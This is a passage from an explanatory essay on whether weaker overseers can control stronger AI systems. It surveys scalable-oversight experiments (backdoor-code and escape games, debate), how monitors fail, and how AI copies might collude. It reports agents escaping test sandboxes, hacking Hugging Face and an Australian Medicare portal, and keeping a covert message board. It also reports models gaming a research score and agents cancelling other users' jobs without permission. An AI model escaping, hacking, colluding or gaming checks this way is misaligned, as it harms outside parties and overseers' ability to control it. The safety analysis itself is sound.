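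Rulers often rely on shared interests instead. Apartheid South Africa allowed only white people in combat roles, and in McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler picks her general from a group that already does well under her. Meng and Paine find in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels usually last a long time, which they attribute to leaders sharing power with the commanders they fought beside. Such arrangements can keep a ruler safe for decades, but they work partly by giving the army what it wants rather than by controlling it.

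Soldiers also depend on civilians for pay, food, fuel and recruits, a dependence that would weaken if governments replaced soldiers with AI. In March 1920, a brigade of several thousand men occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor of Germany. The army's commanders would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. Millions of workers then went on strike, which cut off Berlin's trains, gas and electricity. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. The strike took coordination, but it could succeed only because Kapp needed the strikers. It also helped that much of the army had not joined him.

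These differences help explain why coups are concentrated in poor countries. According to VOA, Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer found that a weak civil society, a government that people do not regard as legitimate and a history of coups are strong predictors of another coup. Rich democracies have both stronger oversight and more legitimate governments, so comparing them with poor countries cannot show how much of their success is due to monitoring.

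Where people have lost faith in elections, they may welcome a coup. Yekple and Mitkov report that 66 per cent of people surveyed across Africa reject military rule, but 54 per cent would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Most supporters of such takeovers want the soldiers to hand power back soon. The juntas that have taken power since 2020 have mostly banned protests, jailed critics or postponed elections. Where they have held elections, as in Chad and Gabon, the coup leader has won.

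## How well do weaker overseers catch what stronger AI systems do?

AI researchers can study when oversight might fail by having weaker models check stronger ones and then widening the gap in capability, which a government can't do with its generals. Their aim is *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let a less capable overseer, either a person or another AI system, supervise a more capable AI system.

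### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side, the *Guard*, has to catch or stop the other, the *Houdini*.

They scored the models with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If *D* is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

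1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24 per cent of the time, one rated 400 points below wins 9 per cent, and one rated 800 points below wins 1 per cent.

Each model has two ratings in every game, because a model that is good at hiding something may not be good at finding it. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general capability rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If two models' Chatbot Arena ratings differ by 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

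Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to rise with general capability between two plateaus. Below some level, a player cannot play at all, so a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above some higher level, the player already plays perfectly, so extra capability doesn't help. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21 cannot lose. The models' ratings roughly followed the expected pattern and levelled off once the models found the winning strategy.

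The upper plateau matters for the monitoring claim because if an overseer can do its task perfectly, the other side gains nothing from being cleverer. Some human monitoring is like this. The date-stamped photographs in Rajasthan showed whether teachers came to school, and would have done so however clever the teachers were.

### Results from the four games

In *Mafia*, five villagers act as Guards and one player is secretly the Houdini. The Houdini eliminates a villager each night, and each day the players discuss whom they suspect and vote one player out. More capable models played both roles better, but skill as a villager rose faster with capability than skill as the Houdini.

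In *Debate*, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard judges who won. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On one other set of questions, capability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

In *Backdoor Code*, a model called the Houdini hides a harmful flaw in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the program. Greater capability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard, because weaker Houdinis often failed to produce a flaw that worked. Working flaws from smarter models were no harder to spot than those from weaker ones.

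In *Wargames*, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won. More capable models were better monitors but hardly any better at escaping.

### Overseeing a strong system in several steps

Developers may not need a weak model to oversee a much stronger one directly. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

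Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general capability, and each extra point of general capability raises both ratings by one point. A developer wants to oversee a system 800 points above its best trusted model.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

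Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds another chance of failure, so four steps are better here than two or eight. Without the Guards' advantage, extra steps do not help. The chance of success would be about 1 per cent with one step and slightly less with two.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a mistake at one step could carry over to the next. In Gujarat, the chain of pollution auditors ended with engineers who had no customers to please, whereas in nested oversight, every overseer after the first was the system being checked at the previous step.

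Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Does capability help the Houdini? | Does capability help the Guard? | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Hardly | Yes | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Yes | Yes, more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Yes, a lot | A little | 10.0% |
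| Wargames | Hardly | Yes | 9.4% |

The gap is the same in all four games, so the spread in win rates suggests that the gap alone does not decide who wins. But some of the spread reflects how easy each game is to win by chance. A judge who guessed at random in Debate would be right half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing, whereas random play would almost never win the other games.

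The two middle columns are better evidence for the monitoring claim. They suggest that the design of a task affects whether extra capability helps the overseer or the system being overseen. A favourable design is not enough if the overseer's job is very hard to begin with. In Wargames, stronger Houdinis (the systems being overseen) gained little from their capability, so the low oversight success rate probably has more to do with the difficulty of the game than with the capability gap.

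The estimated success rates generally fall as the gap widens. This counts against the claim that good monitoring works at any gap, and fits the claim that it works only within a range of gaps. The estimates don't show where that range ends, because they come from extending straight lines through the results, on the assumption that neither side reaches a plateau. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards little more than half the time, so the 10 per cent estimate seems to depend heavily on extending the lines.

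Even reliable oversight may eventually fail if developers have to repeat it. Suppose a company must oversee a new system every year, with a 90 per cent chance of success each time, and a single failure is permanent. After seven years, its chance of still being in control is about 48 per cent.

Games are also a poor model of real oversight. Real systems could be harder to catch than these Houdinis, which hid flaws that were often obvious to human readers and misbehaved only because a prompt told them to. Two debaters with a common goal might also work together to mislead the judge. But a real company, unlike these Guards, can spend weeks inspecting a suspicious program and may get more than one chance to catch a system misbehaving. An overseer who catches one attempt in ten has an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one of twenty, though that is reassuring only if the missed attempts do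 no irreparable harm. Because these differences push in opposite directions, we can infer little from the percentages about how often oversight would succeed in a real company.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed answers could outperform the weaker model. They called this *weak-to-strong generalization*. The strong models usually did outperform the weaker ones, but not by as much as they could have if trained on correct answers.

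Researchers measure success by the share of this gap that the student recovers. For example, the teacher might score 60, and the student might score 80 after learning from correct answers. If the student instead scores 75 after learning from the teacher's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems find better training methods. Two human researchers first spent seven days refining earlier methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematical tasks and 47 per cent on coding, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of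 its commercial models. Some of the copies tried to score well without solving the problem, and the human researchers disqualified those results.

These experiments suggest that a capable student can make good use of a poor teacher, at least when both are small. They are much weaker evidence about whether the teacher could catch the student misbehaving, because the student in these tests has no goal that conflicts with the teacher's. A student with such a goal could learn which answers its teacher approves of and give them only while the teacher was checking.

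### Debates before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. They hoped that a judge who could not find the flaw in a clever debater's argument would still recognise it when an equally clever opponent pointed it out.

Two sets of experiments from 2024 gave mixed support for this hope. Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a text the judges could not see. When a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. When two advisers argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the advisers were more persuasive.

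Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. So some of debate's earlier success may have come from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see, rather than from judges recognizing bad arguments.

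Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to judge statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41 per cent to 58 per cent, while hearing a single adviser did not improve it. Even so, a judge who is wrong 42 per cent of the time would be a weak check on a deceptive system.

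When several human judges voted and Carro and colleagues weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 46 per cent to 65 per cent. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

The results for AI judges were mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 per cent to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 per cent to 79 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models had less room to improve than the people. The results were more favourable to AI judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested disputed claims about COVID-19. Those that imitated people of particular backgrounds reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. The models may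 already have known a lot about COVID-19 from their training, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why debate sometimes helps. In their version, one model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairings they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

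The size of the capability gap did not explain which pairings worked. In one successful pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the problems by itself and the judge only 12.5 per cent. In one unsuccessful pairing, the figures were 65 and 52 per cent. The evidence is tentative, because it covers only five pairings and two kinds of problem, but it suggests that a judge can oversee a much stronger system if it has a good critic and checks what the critic says. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

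### Overseers who defer

People have good reason to trust an AI system they know is usually right, but that trust makes them worse at noticing when it is wrong. If a system is right 75 per cent of the time, an overseer who always agrees with it will also be right 75 per cent of the time without catching a single error.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly. Before talking to the model, half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching the internet, which made them more confident in its answers even when those answers were wrong.

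Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic study from 2022, in which people working with an AI system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. They found that some of this success probably came from people using knowledge that the model lacked. A person can answer the questions she knows and defer to the model on the rest, which raises the team's score without any skill at judging the model's answers. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

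A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that people and AI systems working together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. This suggests that a human check may lose its value once the system is more capable than the person, although the review measured how well people and AI systems work together, not whether people could stop a harmful system.

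### Knowing what to look for

An overseer can also fail at a task well within its ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI models as safety monitors on a signal that a twenty-line program could detect perfectly. The models averaged only 61 per cent, and the more capable ones were not noticeably better. When told what to compare, the same models were almost perfect. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect of capability, but the result supports the view that monitoring depends heavily on knowing what to look for, which makes it less useful against conduct that nobody has thought of.

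Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, reduce the need for any one overseer to understand everything. In their method, a strong agent proposes several actions, and one option is always a safe default such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score every option. The method then chooses the action with the highest value of

*U* − *λP*,

where *U* is the agent's own score for the action, *P* is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default, and *λ* sets how cautious the method is. An action that worries one overseer slightly may still go ahead, but one that worries several of them will lose to the default.

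The level of caution rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after each harmless one. If people will tolerate harm from 5 per cent of actions, 19 harmless actions cancel the extra caution from one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the rate of harm will settle at or below the chosen target, even if the agent faces the worst possible situations. In a coding test, the weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful goals.

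This is a good example of weak parties achieving together what none could alone. But the proof assumes that someone finds out whether each action did harm, which is often the hardest part of monitoring. A target for the average rate of harm also offers little reassurance if one harmful action could be catastrophic.

A task such as judging research may offer no clear sign of harm. AI companies may want AI systems to do safety research, because AI could otherwise develop faster than people can make it safe. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore tested in *TASTE* whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them.

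Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 per cent of pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

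The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows whether the experts' favourites would have led to better research. The result is still a reason not to rely on current models to choose which safety research to pursue. It also suggests that human experts cannot easily check the models' choices, since they need careful discussion to agree with one another.

### What companies noticed in 2026

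Scalable oversight has been studied more than it has been used as a safeguard. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production. Companies rely on security alerts, on AI models that review what other models do, and on staff who decide how to respond. Several incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements.

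In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent left a message for other agents during training. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using this improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

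Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not have to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. It repaired the damage and resumed the tests. The leaders handling the incident were unaware of the message board and did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

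The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following days. Clearwater (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI received another alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two breaches the next day. It then notified Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face's announcement.

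OpenAI's staff had therefore seen warning signs about seven weeks before the second alert. The owners of the block of flats had to spot the manager's padding and also find enough votes to dismiss her. OpenAI's staff also spotted the problem several times, but they did not stop the tests, and those who could have done so did not know enough.

The second case took longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had the task of researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

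- OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after looking back through billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first read it the following afternoon.
- Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September.
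- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, which was three months after the breach itself.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The government then announced the breach, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response. It took people three months to detect the breach, report it and inform the prime minister, although the agent had carried it out in about an hour.

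Anthropic reviewed its own past tests because of OpenAI's disclosure and announced on 30 July that three of its models had been involved in similar incidents, according to Clearwater. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, further restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

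### Did the agents outwit their overseers?

Supporters of the monitoring claim can point out that many of the failures were ordinary. Staff did not pass on a warning, an alert did not stop a test, and an email went unread for almost a day and a half. People could fix all of these without becoming cleverer than the agents. The agents' messages and written reasoning also gave OpenAI's investigators a detailed record of what happened.

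Supporters of the capability claim can fairly reply that the agents found unknown security weaknesses, and that people could not have read billions of runs as they happened. Better organisation could probably have stopped the Hugging Face breach, but the speed and volume of the agents' work made good organisation much harder.

The amount of work AI systems produce may become a problem for overseers before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI now writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also find that people write fewer review comments per line of code as output grows in leading open-source AI projects. They propose that independent auditors should regularly question developers about work they have approved, and that development of that work should stop if nobody can explain it.

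Companies can also have AI systems check the extra work, but someone then has to check those systems. In the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that people may struggle to verify oversight that consists largely of AI. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach relied on reasoning the agents left that people and monitoring software could read, and future investigators may have less of it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

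### Incidents that nobody detected

We cannot infer from these cases how often monitoring fails, because we know only about incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. The four known incidents could be the only ones that occurred, or there could have been forty, of which overseers found one in ten. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If so, the number of known incidents could stay low while the real number rose.

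The disclosed cases may also make monitoring look worse than it is. If a monitor blocks an agent's first forbidden step, the company has little to announce, so the public hears mostly about failures. A rise in disclosures could mean that companies are looking harder for such cases, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement.

The way these incidents were discovered still suggests that others remain unknown. Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its systems, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which had found it only by searching old records. Companies that have not searched their records may have similar cases without knowing it, and those that find any may not have to report them. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the AI transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover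 such events.

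## Can people coordinate over AI better than AI systems coordinate with one another?

A company whose agents keep escaping from their tests could slow down until it has fixed the problem, but it might lose customers to competitors that carry on. Governments have the same worry about rival countries. If no single AI system is powerful enough to escape human control, AI systems may also need to work together to do it, so who ends up in charge may depend partly on which side coordinates better.

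### Why AI companies find it hard to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers must slow the rate at which AI improves. One of his reasons was that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so it could advance faster than people can make it safe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
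2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

An invented example shows why companies might want such an agreement and still break it. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they develop AI at the same speed, each gets half. If only one slows down, the other gets 80. The chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 5 per cent if both slow down, 15 per cent if only one does and 20 per cent if neither does. The table shows each company's expected earnings.

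| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 47.5 | 17 |
| The company races | 68 | 40 |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. But both earn more if they both slow down (47.5 each) than if they both race (40 each).

Companies could agree to slow down and let an inspector fine anyone who cheats. If the inspector has an even chance of noticing, a fine of 42 is just enough to deter a company that expects its rival to keep the agreement, because racing would then bring it 68 minus an expected fine of 21. A company that expects its rival to race would still race, since that brings 19 after the expected fine and slowing down brings only 17. The fine has to exceed 46 before slowing down is better whatever the rival does. Companies therefore have to judge one another's intentions as well as the inspector's chance of catching cheats,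 much as villagers who want to overthrow a tyrant must judge one another. They may also disagree about the danger, and a company whose leaders think that racing adds no risk has nothing to gain from the agreement.

In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading towards very large stock market listings, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it worked on safety.

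Companies sometimes hold back on their own. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also spread good behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that are cheap and attract good staff, but it is less likely to work for slowing down, because a company that slows down loses market share if its rivals do not follow.

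### The antitrust suit

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. On the same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Critics suspected other motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, said Amodei was making a case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic.

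Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give customers less for their money. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety.

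An agreement to develop AI more slowly could protect the public, but it could also shield its members from competitors, as a merchant guild does. The plaintiffs still have to show that several executives publicly praising the same essay amounts to an agreement. Even if they lose, the suit may discourage companies from discussing details such as how much computing power each may use, and a promise to slow down is hard to check without those details.

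Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

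The White House then took a different approach, and on 29 September Trump hosted the leaders of the large AI companies, six of which signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Unless it does, a company that breaks them may be embarrassed but will not be fined.

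### Evaluators inside the companies

Access for outside evaluators has moved faster than the rest of Amodei's plan, partly because a company can grant it without anyone else's agreement. ABC News reports that the evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They could check whether a company keeps its safety promises, which would give rivals more reason to keep theirs.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access like that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

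OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can ask an organisation to delay a report.

These limits are reasonable if they protect trade secrets or keep hackers from learning about a weakness. But a company that is holding back needs to know quickly whether its rivals are too, and those rivals would call the pace of their research confidential. The companies also decide whom to let in, as the polluting factories in Gujarat once did. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them, whereas a bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can impose penalties.

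### What governments would have to agree on

ABC News lists several agreements between governments that Amodei thinks possible, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, or require tests before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be to limit how fast AI systems can develop improved versions of themselves without human help.

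Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This is plausible if both sides slow down. But if one side secretly continues at full speed, a small lead could grow because each improved system may help build the next, whereas a few hidden missiles do not produce more missiles. Satellites could also count missile silos, but to learn how fast a foreign laboratory is improving its models, a state probably needs someone inside, or at least a good view of the laboratory's computers.

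A country that is behind has a further reason to refuse a speed limit, because the limit may keep it behind. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while it continues to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Both policies may be wise, but the export restrictions give China a reason to doubt the motives behind the request for cooperation.

In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn of the other's accidents if the other chooses to report them, but it does not limit what either may build. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay, where he also outlined a possible US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI could take over its own development.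 He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. By late 2026, people had begun to build ways of monitoring AI developers, and several of the most important developers said they wanted to slow down, but nobody had a reliable way to punish a developer that did not.

### Could copies of one model conspire?

AI systems would have some advantages over companies and governments in coordination. If training gives one copy of a model a goal, it probably gives the other copies the same goal. AI systems can also exchange long messages in seconds. Two of them might even inspect each other's code before making a deal, whereas heads of state cannot inspect each other's minds.

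Each advantage has limits. Copies with the same training may work for different users on different tasks, and copies that care about their own survival could have conflicting interests despite identical values. Systems from different developers have less in common than copies do. Reading another system's code helps only if that code actually governs the system's behaviour and the reader can predict from it what the system will do. Developers cannot yet reliably make such predictions from the billions of numbers that make up their own models.

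AI systems also lack a private way to communicate. They usually run on a company's computers and send messages through its software, so the company can read the messages, block them or insert its own. A copy invited to join a plot cannot easily tell whether the invitation came from another copy or from a developer testing it. Like the villagers whose messenger goes from door to door, the copies may all want to revolt and still lack common knowledge of it.

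The similarity between copies of a model could help either side. Large slave conspiracies were likely to leak because any one of many recruits might betray them. But if 200 copies always decide alike, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that anyone reports it is still only 1 per cent. People who rely on informers should therefore prefer a mixture of models. On the other hand, a developer can test one copy to learn how all of them would respond, as long as it behaves the same way outside the test.

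Deciding alike can also hinder coordination. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a road-choice experiment in which drivers do best when they spread out. Agents that received the same warning drew the same conclusion and reacted in the same direction, so the group did badly. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. The effect depended on the message and the model, since most agents stayed fairly evenly balanced when they received a tip about the roads without the warning. Being identical makes coordination easy when everyone must do the same thing, but not when the task requires a division of labour.

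### How teams of AI agents perform

Recent experiments show that AI agents often work together badly even when they share a task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. It used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model on two programming tasks.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.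 The agents therefore had to decide how many patients with sepsis to leave untreated to reduce costs.

Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight coders that could not communicate with one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

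Teamwork did not consistently become less safe as models improved. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will act from the model's capability, or from how safely one copy acts alone.

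Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the whole program on real data less often than single agents did. When they noticed that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as somebody else's job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the results for the news recommender less well.

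Letting the agents use a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. It also did best when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who made unethical requests.

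The members of these teams at least had the same instructions, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people and had to share something scarce. Across 77 scenarios, it compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In the clinic, success means that an urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the clinic finds a new one for the patient who gave up that slot.

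| What the users share | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Time to test software before a release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent granted one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

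With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5's agents never did. Trials with such interference usually had better overall results.

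More communication did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded 81 per cent of the time with only the shared calendar and patient notes, and about 70 per cent when they could also message one another. Simple instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the teams did better than the single agent, but the single agent did not get the same instructions.

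### Bad colleagues can still be good conspirators

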